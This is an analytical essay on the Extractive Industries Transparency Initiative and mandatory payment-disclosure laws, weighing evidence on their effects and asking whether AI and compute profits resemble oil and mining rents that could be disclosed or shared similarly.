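# The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative as a model for AI revenue transparency

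## What the EITI and Publish What You Pay ask companies and governments to disclose

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is an international standard for disclosing how countries manage their oil, gas and mining industries and what those industries pay the state. It began in 2003, has its secretariat in Oslo, and applies to countries that join voluntarily. Publish What You Pay, a civil society campaign that began in 2002, campaigns for laws requiring companies to publish what they pay governments for oil, gas and minerals. Both are based on the idea that citizens cannot question a government about money they don't know about.

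The case for applying the EITI model to profits from AI and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) rests on three premises. The first is that AI profits resemble income from oil and minerals in the ways that matter. The second is that the danger comes from money being hidden from the public, rather than from visible money being shared among few people. The third is that disclosure reduces this danger. Nobody seems to have published a worked-out "EITI for AI", only proposals that come close to one, so the comparison has to start from what the EITI does.

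### Rents and the resource curse

A rent is income above what it takes to keep labour, capital and other inputs in their present use. If a barrel of oil costs $25 to produce, counting a normal return to investors, and sells for $70, the remaining $45 is rent. The company would keep pumping for much less than $70, so a government can take a large part of the rent in royalties, taxes or a share of the oil without stopping production. Whoever grants the licences therefore controls a great deal of money.

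The resource curse is the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse government or slower development than their wealth would suggest. Researchers dispute its causes and extent, and Norway and Botswana are the usual counterexamples. One political explanation is that a state funded by oil does not depend on taxpayers, so it has less reason to bargain with them, and they have less reason to ask where the money goes. Another explanation is corruption, since resource rents are large and pass through few institutions, often a single ministry or state oil company. Economists also point to the "Dutch disease", named after the Netherlands' experience with natural gas. Resource exports bring in foreign money, which pushes up the exchange rate and local wages until factories and farms can no longer compete abroad. Commodity prices also fluctuate, so a government that sets its budget when prices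 are high has to cut spending when they fall.

Publishing payments bears on the first two of these explanations. It does nothing to the exchange rate.

The sums can be a large share of government revenue. The EITI's *Revenue collection* page counts a country as resource dependent when the sector supplies more than a fifth of government revenue or export earnings. In Burkina Faso, a large gold producer, mining brings in 15% to 20% of public revenue depending on the year, according to *Le Burkina Faso va quitter l'Initiative pour la transparence dans les industries*, a Radio France Internationale report reposted by Cridem.

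### Why one asked for law and the other for volunteers

In 1999 Global Witness, a London investigative group, described how oil money was vanishing from Angola's state accounts during the civil war, and called on the oil companies to publish what they paid. When BP said in 2001 that it would, Angola's state oil company, Sonangol, threatened to end BP's contract. Campaigners concluded that a company that discloses alone risks losing its licence to a competitor that does not. They reasoned that a legal duty at home would give the company an excuse for disclosing and would apply to its rivals too. Publish What You Pay, the coalition that grew out of this campaign in 2002, asked for mandatory disclosure, enforced by regulators in the countries where the companies raise their money.

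The British government took a different approach with the EITI, which Tony Blair, then prime minister, proposed in 2002. A London conference agreed its principles the next year. Countries choose whether to join, and Mining Weekly's *Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* calls it a voluntary framework. The EITI needed host governments because they sign the contracts and receive the money, so only they can report what was received. They can also compel disclosure from state oil companies and from private firms not listed on a foreign stock exchange. A voluntary scheme spared oil companies and their home governments a fight over regulation, which was probably part of its appeal.

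Members can leave the EITI, as Burkina Faso did in December 2026 after 17 years. Mensah (2026) reported in *Burkina Faso quits global mining transparency body* that the economy minister, Aboubakar Nacanabo, argued that the EITI had drifted since 2023 from its task of matching company payments with state receipts, and rejected its remarks about civic freedom as unfounded. A new state secretariat will trace the mining money instead and report to the President and Prime Minister. The government has not said whether companies or civic groups will have seats on it.

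### How a country goes through the EITI

The EITI's *2025 Progress Report* counted 55 member countries, with Chile the latest to join. Burkina Faso's exit reduces that to 54. The current rules are the 2023 Standard, which the EITI launched in Dakar in June 2023. The EITI Board does not plan to vote on revisions until late 2028.

Much of the EITI Standard is less binding than a summary suggests. According to the EITI, "required" and "must" mark duties that count in a country's assessment. "Expected" means the national group has to discuss the item and record why it did or did not disclose it, and "encouraged" means the item is optional.

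To join the EITI, a government publicly states that it intends to implement the initiative, appoints a senior person to lead the work, and commits to working with companies and civil society.

Representatives of government, companies and civil society then form a multi-stakeholder group, a national body that oversees everything else. Each side picks its own members, and the civil society members must be independent of both the government and the companies. They must also be able to speak freely about how the country manages its resources, without reprisal. These requirements concern a country's political system as much as its accounts, and some countries fail to meet them. Of the six members that the EITI's *Countries* page lists as suspended, three (Cameroon, the Central African Republic and Mexico) are suspended for inadequate stakeholder engagement.

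The group agrees which payments are material, meaning that leaving them out or misstating them could significantly affect how complete the disclosure is. It considers taxes, royalties, bonuses, licence fees and the state's share of production. It sets thresholds for kinds of payment and for companies, and records its reasons. Unless there are serious practical barriers, the government must also publish its total receipts from the sector by type, including those from small payers.

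Companies report what they paid and government agencies report what they received, broken down by company, agency, type of payment and project. A project usually means the operations under one contract or licence, so a district can see what its own mine paid. The figures may be no older than the second-to-last complete accounting period, so data for 2023 had to be published by the end of 2025. Where the state sells its own oil, it must publish volumes and proceeds for each buyer. The country's multi-stakeholder group must also look for barter deals and loans that the state repays in oil. The EITI credits Angola's reports with revealing that the country's oil-backed loans with Chinese investors came to $16 billion in 2022.

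In the traditional reconciliation procedure, an independent firm compares what companies report paying with what the government reports receiving, and investigates the differences. The 2023 Standard lets the multi-stakeholder group choose among procedures endorsed by the EITI Board, including some that use figures from only one side. The EITI wants governments and companies to routinely publish audited data on their own websites, and about 37% of the required data is now published this way. Nacanabo's complaint about drift therefore has some basis, though his government may have had other reasons for leaving.

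Countries must publish the full text, including annexes, of every extraction contract or licence that they grant or amend from 1 January 2021. Publishing older contracts is encouraged but not required. Companies that hold or apply for licences must name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Each country sets the minimum stake that must be disclosed, and the Standard encourages a threshold of 10% or lower. Open Ownership's *2023 EITI Standard* (2023) pointed out that countries must now request disclosure of stakes of any size held by politicians and other politically exposed people, since even a small stake can be a conflict of interest when a ministry awards a licence. Companies listed on a stock exchange can link to their exchange filings instead of naming their owners.

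Finally, the EITI assesses the country in a process called **validation**. *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026), in the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay, reports that this happens every two to four years and produces a score out of 100. A "poor" score puts a country at risk of suspension, and a "very poor" one puts it at risk of delisting if it fails to make progress in later assessments. Iraq scored 55.5 in March 2025 and Angola 63.5 that June. Liberia scored 80 in July 2026, which allAfrica's *Liberia Earns 'Very Good' Eiti Rating* (2026) reported as "very good" under the 2023 Standard. Honduras lost its membership in 2025 after its work on the EITI stalled. The score measures how well a country meets the Standard, not whether disclosure has improved government, and a country with a corrupt mining sector could in principle score high.

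### An invented reconciliation

If a country's three mining companies together report paying the government $140m in a year, but the government reports receiving $131m, the firm reconciling the figures goes through the $9m gap company by company.

| | Company reports paying | Government reports receiving | Gap | What the tracing finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $80m | $76m | $4m | A royalty that left the company's account on 30 December and entered the treasury's books in January |
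| Company B | $45m | $42m | $3m | A land fee that went to a provincial government, outside the treasury's figures |
| Company C | $15m | $13m | $2m | A licence bonus for which the company has a bank receipt and no agency has a record |
| Total | $140m | $131m | $9m | |

Bookkeeping differences explain $7m of the $9m gap. The remaining $2m is for an auditor or the police to investigate, and nobody would have known to look for it without figures for both company payments and government receipts. The figures also have to be compared company by company, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total.

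If the payments companies report exactly match the receipts the government reports, the public knows that the money companies paid reached the state, but not yet whether the state should have received more.

Nigeria shows how large that second amount can be. Its 1993 production-sharing contracts, which set how the state and the oil companies divide the oil, provided for a review after 15 years, but the review did not happen. A 2019 study estimated that this had cost the country between $16 billion and $28 billion, according to the EITI. Every payment in those years could have matched its receipt, because the companies owed only what the old terms demanded. The study modelled Nigeria's published oil revenue data and contributed to a change in the law in November 2019 that raised royalty rates. But reconciliation alone would not have found the problem, because finding it also required reading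 the contracts and working out what better terms would have brought in.

Reconciliation misses profit shifting in a similar way. If a mine sells its ore to a sister company in a low-tax country for $80m less than the market price, a host country that taxes profits at 30% loses $24m. The mine still pays all the tax due on the profit it declares, and the treasury receives all of it, so the company's and government's figures match. The disclosures that would help most are among the weaker parts of the Standard. Companies are "encouraged" to publish their costs by project and to reveal whether a buyer is a related party. Governments are "required" to describe how they monitor costs, but only "expected" to publish the audits.

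Goods that leave a country undeclared produce no payment to compare. Cambier (2026), in *L'ITIE lance son sommet à Bruxelles sur la transparence des ressources naturelles*, reported an example from the EITI's own work. Cameroon declared gold exports of 22 kg for 2023, while the United Arab Emirates recorded imports of more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon. Finding the gap required the importing country's trade statistics, which the Standard suggests comparing with export figures.

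### Laws that bind the companies

The EITI covers a company only while the country where it operates remains a member. Publish What You Pay wanted companies to have a disclosure duty that would continue even if the host government left, and it largely achieved this over the 2010s.

The European Union's 2013 Accounting Directive requires large or listed companies that extract oil, gas or minerals, or log primary forest, to publish each year what they paid to every government, by project. It covers any payment or series of related payments of €100,000 or more. The United Kingdom implemented this through the Reports on Payments to Governments Regulations 2014, with a threshold of £86,000. Canada's Extractive Sector Transparency Measures Act, in force since 2015, has a threshold of C$100,000. These laws cover payments abroad as well as at home. A gold miner listed in Toronto must therefore still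 publish what it pays Burkina Faso, although that country has left the EITI and no longer reports its receipts for comparison.

The United States legislated first and has had the most trouble implementing its law. Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make listed oil, gas and mining companies report their payments to governments. A court threw out the SEC's first rule in 2013 after the oil industry sued, and Congress cancelled the second in early 2017. The third, adopted in December 2020, made the first reports due in 2024, but it is weaker than the earlier rules. It defines a project by the type of resource, the type of operation and the province or state, so a company can combine its payments for two mines in one province into a single figure. Of the four regimes, this one's standing in 2026 is the least certain, because the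 SEC can rewrite its rule even though only Congress can repeal the statute.

The United States began implementing the EITI Standard in 2014 and withdrew in November 2017, citing a poor fit with its legal framework. The EITI's chair, Fredrik Reinfeldt, called the decision "a disappointing, backwards step" (EITI, 2017). Devex's *Developing countries call for EITI reform after US exit* reported that some people in developing countries and civil society were calling for the US government and American oil companies to have less influence over the initiative. The EITI lists the United States among the eight countries that withdrew or lost their membership before Burkina Faso left. The US withdrawal is awkward for an AI version because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

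### What "AI revenue transparency" could mean

The EITI uses "revenue" to mean what a government receives, while a company's accounts use it to mean what customers pay. Someone who asks for "AI revenue transparency" could mean either of these, or profit, and each calls for a different disclosure.

The EITI and the four laws above cover *payments to governments*. For an AI company, these would be mainly taxes, plus any fees or profit shares a government had negotiated, perhaps in return for land or electricity.

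In country-by-country reporting, a multinational states its activity, profit and tax in each country where it operates. Under rules that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed in 2015, groups with yearly turnover of at least €750m file this report with tax authorities, which keep it confidential. A 2021 EU directive requires companies to publish a version of it for financial years starting from 22 June 2024, so many companies' first public reports are due by the end of 2026. The public version gives separate figures for each EU member state and for countries on the EU's tax blacklists, and combined figures for the rest of the world. This duty is easy to confuse with the duty to report payments for oil and minerals, because the two are in adjacent chapters of the Accounting Directive, but it applies to every industry.

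*A company's sales* fall under ordinary financial reporting. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish them, often by region or line of business, but private companies in many countries don't have to.

The three figures can differ greatly. Suppose an AI company's customers in one country spend $500m a year on subscriptions, which a local subsidiary resells. The subsidiary pays its parent abroad $480m for the right to sell the service, spends $10m on staff and offices, and declares a profit of $10m. At a tax rate of 25%, it owes $2.5m. Leaving sales tax aside, an EITI-style report for that country would contain only the $2.5m, and if the government recorded the same amount, the reconciliation would find no discrepancy. A full country-by-country report would add the $10m of profit and the $500m of sales. Readers could then see that only $10m of the $500m was declared as profit in the country,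 but not that $480m went to the parent. If the parent sold the subscriptions directly from abroad, the report would count the $500m in the parent's country, and only a breakdown of sales by customer location would show where the money came from.

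## Whether disclosing payments has improved government

Disclosing payments can improve government only if someone publishes usable data, someone else reads them and can act on them, and an official or a company then faces consequences. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Studies of tax revenue and growth mostly favour the EITI, while studies of corruption are split. All of these results are hard to interpret because the countries that joined differ from those that did not.

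Whether disclosure deters bribery depends as much on the size of the penalty as on the chance of getting caught. *Governance in extractive industries and resource revenue mobilization in developing countries* (Pafadnam, 2024) draws on a model by the economists Ivar Kolstad and Arne Wiig in which an official weighs a bribe against the risk of getting caught. In a simple version, the official takes a bribe *b* if *b* > *p* × *c*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *c* is the value of the penalty. Suppose the bribe is $1m and disclosure raises the chance of getting caught from 5% to 50%. If the penalty is worth $3m, the expected loss rises from $150,000 to $1.5m and the official no longer gains by taking the bribe. If the penalty is worth only $300,000, the expected loss rises to $150,000 and the official still takes the money.

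### Where the chain breaks

Publication itself is patchy. Contracts are a good test because the EITI has required members to publish new ones since 2021. The EITI's *Unlocking progress* counted 41 of 55 members (75%) publishing at least some contracts in October 2024. *Unfinished Business*, a 2023 survey by Pitman and Menard, who campaign for contract disclosure, counted 40 of 57 (70%). Most of the difference in percentages comes from the change in membership.

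The real disagreement is over progress and completeness. The EITI reports a rise because it measures from 2021, when the count was 35 countries. Pitman and Menard conclude that progress has stalled because they start from an earlier EITI count of 37 out of 53 countries in 2020, which is also 70%. On completeness, the EITI credits 16 countries in mining and 16 in petroleum with publishing all or most of their contracts. The campaigners found only 10 countries that disclose well in both sectors, although a few countries have only one of the two. They put 37 in the group that publishes partially or not at all. Only 10 countries had listed their active contracts in their EITI reports. Without such a list, nobody can check whether a country has published everything, and the EITI concedes that completeness is difficult to assess.

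Published data are also useful only if people read them. *Identifying Key Enabling Factors for Successfully Leveraging the EITI Process* (2026), a study funded by the German development ministry (BMZ), drew on interviews with 20 people from companies, lenders, governments, civil society and the EITI itself. Some said EITI reports were too complicated and came too late to be of much use. One interviewee said that "information just does not trickle down," and local governments, which have the least capacity to analyse the figures, seemed to get little from them.

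Readers who find a problem may have no way to pursue it. In *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, Fenton Villar recounts complaints that governments can pick the members of the national group, although the Standard is supposed to prevent this for civil society's seats. In some countries, officials invited civil society representatives to meetings too late for them to influence the agenda. Governments have also failed to act on recommendations after auditors noted serious irregularities. Critics call it "mock compliance" when a government publishes enough to please foreigners but changes nothing else.

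Disclosing payments has sometimes led to reform. In Madagascar, EITI data showed that more than $12m from the Ambatovy mine had accumulated between 2012 and 2018 without reaching local authorities, and the country then tightened its regulations. *From resources to revenues* (2026), which the EITI commissioned from Koinon Consulting, reports this example.

### Who joins, and what happens to corruption

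Governments choose whether to join the EITI, so differences between members and non-members may not be effects of joining. A finance minister who wants cleaner accounts might join, hire better auditors and renegotiate mining contracts in the same year. Another government might join to attract aid. If revenue then rises, the other reforms or the aid could be the reason. Selection can also make membership look harmful. In a comparison of scores for 2007, members looked more corrupt than non-members, probably because of which countries had joined rather than any effect of joining. *An analysis of the Extractive Industry Transparency Initiative implementation process* (Lujala, 2018) therefore argued that evaluations must correct for selection, both in which countries join and in which go on to implement the Standard.

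*Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known sceptical result. The researchers used World Bank data on governance and development for 1996–2014 to study the first 16 countries to reach "compliant" status, the EITI's term at the time for meeting its full requirements. On most measures, these countries did no better during compliance than before it, and no better than other countries. The researchers suggested four reasons: the EITI's narrow mandate, its voluntary nature, resistance from those with something to lose, and its dependence on a strong civil society.

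Comparing members with other countries removes trends that affect all countries, but it doesn't make the two groups alike. Fenton Villar raises two further problems with the corruption part of that study. Many members had joined only recently, and countries typically took 17 months to move from a public commitment to candidate status and another four years to comply, so a slow effect would barely have shown up. The World Bank also rescales its corruption index every year and warns against comparing scores across years.

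Fenton Villar's own study covers 78 developing countries, 33 of them EITI members, and uses a different index of perceived corruption whose scale stays constant. Its basic equation is Δ*Y* = α + β*D* + ε. Δ*Y* is a country's change in corruption score from 2002 to 2016, *D* is 1 for members and 0 for others, α is the average change among non-members, β is the extra change among members, and ε is the change the equation doesn't explain. In 2002 the two groups differed by roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or more in income, aid and corruption. Fenton Villar therefore weighted the non-members so that, as a group, they matched the members on these and other characteristics, such as press freedom and conflict.

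After this adjustment, corruption scores had improved significantly more among members, with the strongest evidence for the 21 that had reached compliance. This is the most careful of the corruption studies, but reweighting can only balance characteristics measured in 2002, so it can't account for a reforming government that took office in 2006. This objection applies especially to the result for compliant countries, because a government that manages to comply is probably more capable or more determined than one that doesn't.

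The interviews in BMZ's study are more useful than its statistical analysis, which had no comparison group. The researchers ran a separate regression for each country, with about 15 yearly observations, and compared years inside and outside the EITI. Perceptions of corruption improved markedly in Zambia and Senegal and did not change significantly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The same method yields a significant deterioration in the Netherlands, which few people would attribute to the EITI. Some of the labels in the results table are also wrong. For example, Burkina Faso's improvement is labelled not significant despite a p-value of 0.00.

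### Tax revenue, growth and credit

The results for government revenue are more favourable. Kinda (2025), in *Driving fiscal growth*, matched EITI members with similar non-members among 83 countries over 2001–2017 and found that membership raised tax revenue. Pafadnam compared 33 countries that joined with 34 that did not over 1995–2020 and estimated that the EITI raised government revenue from resources by 1.84 percentage points of GDP. For a country with a GDP of $20bn, that would be $368m a year.

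To address selection, Pafadnam compared joiners' trends before membership with those of other countries, and used a method that allows for different joining dates and for suspensions. These checks help account for reforms that began years before membership, but much less for those that began in the same year. Pafadnam attributes the gain to a better investment climate, more foreign investment and higher exports. This explanation is quite different from the EITI's founding idea. If it is right, membership may work largely as a signal to investors, and revenue could rise even if no citizens read the reports.

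Pafadnam, in *How does implementing the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) affect economic growth?*, studied 99 developing countries from 1995 to 2019 and found that growth in GDP per head rose by 0.69 percentage points with EITI implementation. The effect appeared in the first two years and again around the fifth and sixth, but not in the long term. One explanation Pafadnam offered for the lack of a long-term effect is that the EITI did not reduce corruption. Corrigan, in *Assessing the impact of EITI membership*, also found economic gains without a significant improvement in corruption, and suggested that aid or foreign investment might explain the gains better than transparency.

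EITI membership may matter more where resources dominate the economy. *Does EITI prevent the natural resource curse in financial development?* (2024), from CERDI, a development economics centre in France, compares how much banks and other lenders lent to the private sector in 30 members and 41 other resource-rich countries over 1995–2019. It uses the same kind of reweighting as Fenton Villar. Members had less private credit than non-members where resource rents were small, but more once rents passed about 15% of GDP. At 20%, each stage of EITI implementation was associated with extra credit worth 3% of GDP. The estimates become very large at rents of 80% of GDP, but only Timor-Leste reached that level, in a single year. Private credit is also a very indirect measure of whether a government answers to its citizens.

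### The EITI's own figures, and one mine in Congo

Koinon's report for the EITI describes about 20 projects in which national groups used the data to support revenue collection. In Ghana, the government planned to sell part of its future gold royalties at a valuation of $500m to $750m. In a model that the EITI commissioned, they were worth up to $1.5bn, and the president suspended the sale in 2021. The EITI estimates that this preserved $270m to $300m.

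The $4.9bn that the EITI reports for Burkina Faso is the estimated value of minerals smuggled out over ten years, not the tax lost on them. At an illustrative royalty rate of 5%, the lost royalties would be $245m. The amounts the report gives for missing money recovered or fraud caught by reconciliation are much smaller: at least $1m in export taxes in Zambia and $350,000 in Mozambique. The largest benefits seem to come from analysing contracts and prices, as with Nigeria's oil contracts.

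The EITI's most impressive claim concerns Sicomines, a copper and cobalt venture in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under the 2008 deal, Chinese companies would lend money for a mine and for roads, hospitals and other infrastructure, and the mine's earnings would repay the loans. According to AidData's *Sicomines Copper Cobalt Mine Chinese Financing for Transition Minerals*, the planned loans came to $9bn, including $6bn for infrastructure, at a time when the government's annual budget was $2.7bn. Pressure from the International Monetary Fund later cut the infrastructure part to $3bn. The Chinese side held 68% of the venture and Congo's state mining company 32%.

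In 2017 the partners secretly signed an amendment that sped up payments to the Chinese investors and slowed the repayment of infrastructure spending. A study commissioned by the EITI in Congo examined the terms in 2021. *DRC Urged to Renegotiate its $6bn Infrastructure-for-minerals Deal with Chinese Investors* reported that a draft of the study called the deal "unconscionable", though the study had no legal force. President Félix Tshisekedi criticised the contract the same year. In 2023 the state's financial inspectorate concluded that Congo had received infrastructure worth only $822m while the Chinese side had gained almost $11bn, according to The EastAfrican's *Kinshasa reviews mining deal with Chinese firms to seal loopholes*. The inspectorate demanded $20bn for infrastructure. Tshisekedi took the matter to China that May, and in January 2024 the government announced a new commitment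 of $7bn.

The EITI describes the increase from $3bn to $7bn as $4bn in additional revenue that it helped to secure. That description is generous, because the $4bn is promised construction rather than cash for the treasury, and in 15 years the investors had delivered little more than a quarter of what they previously promised. Congo had wanted $17bn, the South China Morning Post reported, and its stake stayed at 32% despite calls to raise it to 70%. The head of the Congolese Anti-Corruption League welcomed the deal as a step forward but pointed out that Sicomines still paid no taxes, according to Bizcommunity's *DRC revisits China mining deal for $7bn infrastructure investment*.

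Still, the EITI probably did help. A tax-exempt venture makes few payments to reconcile, so Congo's losses could be found only by reading the contract and its hidden amendment. The EITI study did this two years before the inspectorate reported. The finding led to a negotiation only after a president and a state auditor acted on it, and nobody can say how much less they would have obtained without the study.

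### Companies that can move their profits

Publish What You Pay's founders feared that a company disclosing its payments alone would lose business to rivals, and they seem to have been right. *Self-regulation, corruption, and competitiveness in extractive industries* (Elfenbein and Pasipanodya, 2025) found that companies that endorsed the EITI at first lost ground in corrupt markets. These companies then lobbied for mandatory disclosure and gained a substantial advantage once it took effect. A 2020 study by Thomas Rauter found that companies subject to mandatory disclosure laws paid host governments more. They also invested less and won fewer licences than competitors outside the laws.

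Banks are the nearest test of what disclosure does to companies with mobile profits, because a bank can book its profits in many places, while a mine has to stay where the ore is. Since 2015 the European Union has required banks to publish their turnover, staff, profit and tax for each country. Michael Overesch and Hubertus Wolff compared multinational European banks with banks that the rule did not affect and found that the multinationals' tax expenses rose, especially at those active in tax havens. Preetika Joshi, Edmund Outslay and Anh Persson found that banks shifted less income through their financial subsidiaries, but that the tax rates of whole groups did not change significantly. Selection is less of a problem here because disclosure was mandatory, but regulators were changing many other rules for banks in the same years, which makes the effect of disclosure harder to isolate.

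Confidential reporting may work about as well as public reporting. In a separate study, Joshi compared companies just above and just below the €750m turnover threshold for reporting to tax authorities. Having to report raised effective tax rates by 1 to 2 percentage points, or $10m to $20m on a profit of $1bn. Tax authorities could use the confidential reports to open an audit, which most citizens cannot do. The EU's public reports for other industries are too new for a comparable test.

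### Paying the rents to citizens

Some economists would rather change who receives the money. In 2003 Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed that Nigeria pay its oil revenue directly to its citizens. Todd Moss, who promoted "oil to cash" payments at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, argued that governments should then tax back part of the money so that they would depend on taxpayers again.

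Alaska has the best-known scheme of this kind. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and related income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it. Since 1982 the state has used part of the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found an increase in part-time work but no fall in overall employment, despite a common worry that such payments discourage work.

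A dividend doesn't depend on people reading reports, because residents notice when their cheque shrinks. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which left each resident with $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians may set the amount in the annual budget. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators have continued to pay less than the old formula would give. Residents knew what they had lost and punished a politician for it, but most of the money was not restored.

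Alaska also had working courts, competitive elections and public accounts before it paid its first dividend, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen in a country without them. A dividend is only a share of what the state collects, so if an oil company underpays its royalties, the cheques get smaller, and residents need the company's figures to find out why.

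## Whether AI profits are like oil and mining rents

Alaska could set up its dividend because the state owned the land above its largest oilfield, the field could not move, and the oil sold for far more than it cost to pump. The case for treating AI profits the same way is weaker wherever they lack these features.

### Three kinds of rent

Income can exceed costs for different reasons. A *scarcity rent* arises when supply is limited and hard to expand, as with land in a city centre or oil that is cheap to extract. A *monopoly rent* arises when a company can keep rivals out, for example because its customers' software works only with its products. The *reward for innovation* is what a company earns from a better product until others copy it.

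A heavy tax on an oilfield's scarcity rent need not stop production, but the same tax on the profits from innovation reduces the incentive to innovate again. If the profits come from a monopoly, a government can also make the company open its market to rivals, in which case the money goes to customers through lower prices rather than to the government.

Competition can reduce rents in AI. AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which cloud companies lease by the hour. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU-hour sells for $3 and costs $2 to provide, including the chip, the building, the electricity and a normal return to investors. The remaining $1 is rent. A rival that can buy the same chips at the same price can offer the hour for $2.50, and as more companies build data centres, the price falls towards $2.

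A barrel of oil that costs $15 to produce and sells for $70 earns a rent of $55. If the cheapest oil left for rivals to drill costs $60 a barrel, and the world still needs some of it, the price cannot stay below $60 for long. The owner of the cheaper field then keeps a rent of at least $45 a barrel unless demand weakens or new cheap oil is discovered.

A GPU-hour can earn rent like a barrel of oil for a while. If chips or grid connections are in short supply, rivals cannot expand, and the $1 of rent per hour lasts until factories and power stations catch up with demand. The cloud company may not keep that rent, though. A chip that customers use for 25,000 hours over its life earns $25,000 in rent, so the chip maker can charge almost that much more for it and still find buyers.

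### From chip maker to model developer

Profits seem to be concentrated at NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, which reported an operating profit of $77.5bn for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Amazon (2026) reported $17.8bn for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the quarter to the end of September. Google Cloud made $11.1bn in the same period, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

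The two best-known independent model developers lost money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567m, according to its filing for a stock market listing (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half to $10bn (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), but its operating loss was more than $10.9bn (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

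| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (chips) | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | $67 |
| AWS (cloud) | $46.0bn | $17.8bn | $39 |
| Google Cloud (cloud) | $30.7bn | $11.1bn | $36 |
| Anthropic (models) | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$3 |
| OpenAI (models) | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn | −$109 |

Much of NVIDIA's profit is probably rent. Its products cost about $25 to make for every $100 of sales, and its operating expenses, which include research, were only $9.2bn. It is harder to say which kind of rent this is, but all three are probably present, because few factories can make such chips, many customers have written their software for NVIDIA's products, and the chips are very good. Competition has not reduced the margin so far. Sales doubled in a year, and the gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8%.

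The cloud figures overstate the rent, because operating profit includes the normal return that investors need. If a cloud company has $400bn of data centres and its investors want 10% a year, it has to earn $10bn a quarter before it earns any rent. The profit also depends on how long the company expects its chips to last, since it spreads their cost over those years. Amazon as a whole spent $42.4bn more over twelve months than its operations brought in, mostly because of AI investment. AWS and Google Cloud also sell a lot of ordinary storage and computing. Microsoft does not publish a separate profit for its cloud service, Azure, and the $40.6bn that Haranas lists covers a wider segment of the company.

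Anthropic's loss also needs some adjustment because it includes $2bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Excluding these charges and stock-based pay, the company had an operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter. Nolan reports that expensive computing capacity bought at short notice put pressure on its profits, as did price cuts and discounts that reduced revenue by about $600m. Both fit the GPU-hour example, in which suppliers and customers each take part of the gain.

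AI developers lose money, as oil companies do while they are still exploring, and their investors presumably expect large profits later. But an oil company that finds a field with low extraction costs can profit from it for decades, while a model developer's lead over its rivals often lasts only months.

### Chip makers that fund their customers

Some of these companies finance each other, which makes the figures harder to interpret. In November 2025 NVIDIA said it would invest up to $10bn in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5bn. Anthropic committed to buying $30bn of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure, running on NVIDIA chips. Such deals, which critics call "circular financing", are legal, and the companies announced this one themselves.

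Suppose a chip maker buys $10bn of shares in a model developer, which spends the $10bn on chips that cost $2.5bn to make. The chip maker reports sales of $10bn and a gross profit of $7.5bn. The investment does not count as a cost, because the chip maker now holds shares worth $10bn. In cash, however, it has paid out $12.5bn and received $10bn. If the developer prospers, the chip maker can sell the shares and receive its profit in cash. If the developer fails, the shares are worthless and the chip maker has lost $2.5bn on a deal it first reported as a $7.5bn profit.

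A company that invests in a customer can also record gains when that customer's valuation rises. Amazon sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of it. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded pre-tax gains of $9.5bn on its Anthropic investments and total net income of $21.2bn. Those gains came from a higher estimate of Anthropic's value, not from customer payments.

Adding up revenues along the chain also counts the same money more than once. If a user pays a developer $100, the developer pays a cloud company $60 of it, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $30 of that, the three companies report $190 in total revenue. To measure "AI revenue", a government would have to subtract what the companies pay each other.

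### The "intelligence curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could weaken the bond between governments and citizens, as oil has done in many countries. They call this the "intelligence curse". They start from the reasons powerful institutions have for looking after people. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated, productive citizens pay more tax, and companies pay well because they need skilled staff. Another reason is that people can vote, strike or revolt.

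A government funded by oil has less economic reason to invest in its citizens, because better schools don't raise its revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect once it can do most jobs more cheaply than people can. Wages and the taxes on them would shrink. Governments would depend on taxing AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and would gain more from power stations and data centres than from education. Citizens would then have less bargaining power, since neither employers nor the treasury would need their work.

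They think the effect could be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, but AI might eventually replace many of them too. Oil also runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop the rest of its economy.

Drago and Laine accept that rents alone do not determine how well people fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths were still at 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face, since a ruler who fears revolt has a reason to share the money. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people for long, because AI could also help governments detect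 and suppress one.

No large democracy today depends on AI rents for its revenue. NVIDIA's operating profit is about $310bn a year at its latest quarterly rate. If the company paid the full US federal tax rate of 21% on all of it, the treasury would receive $65bn, a little over 1% of federal revenue. The EITI's threshold for resource dependence is 20%. In most oil states, the government owns the oil and receives the rent directly, whereas AI rents go first to shareholders.

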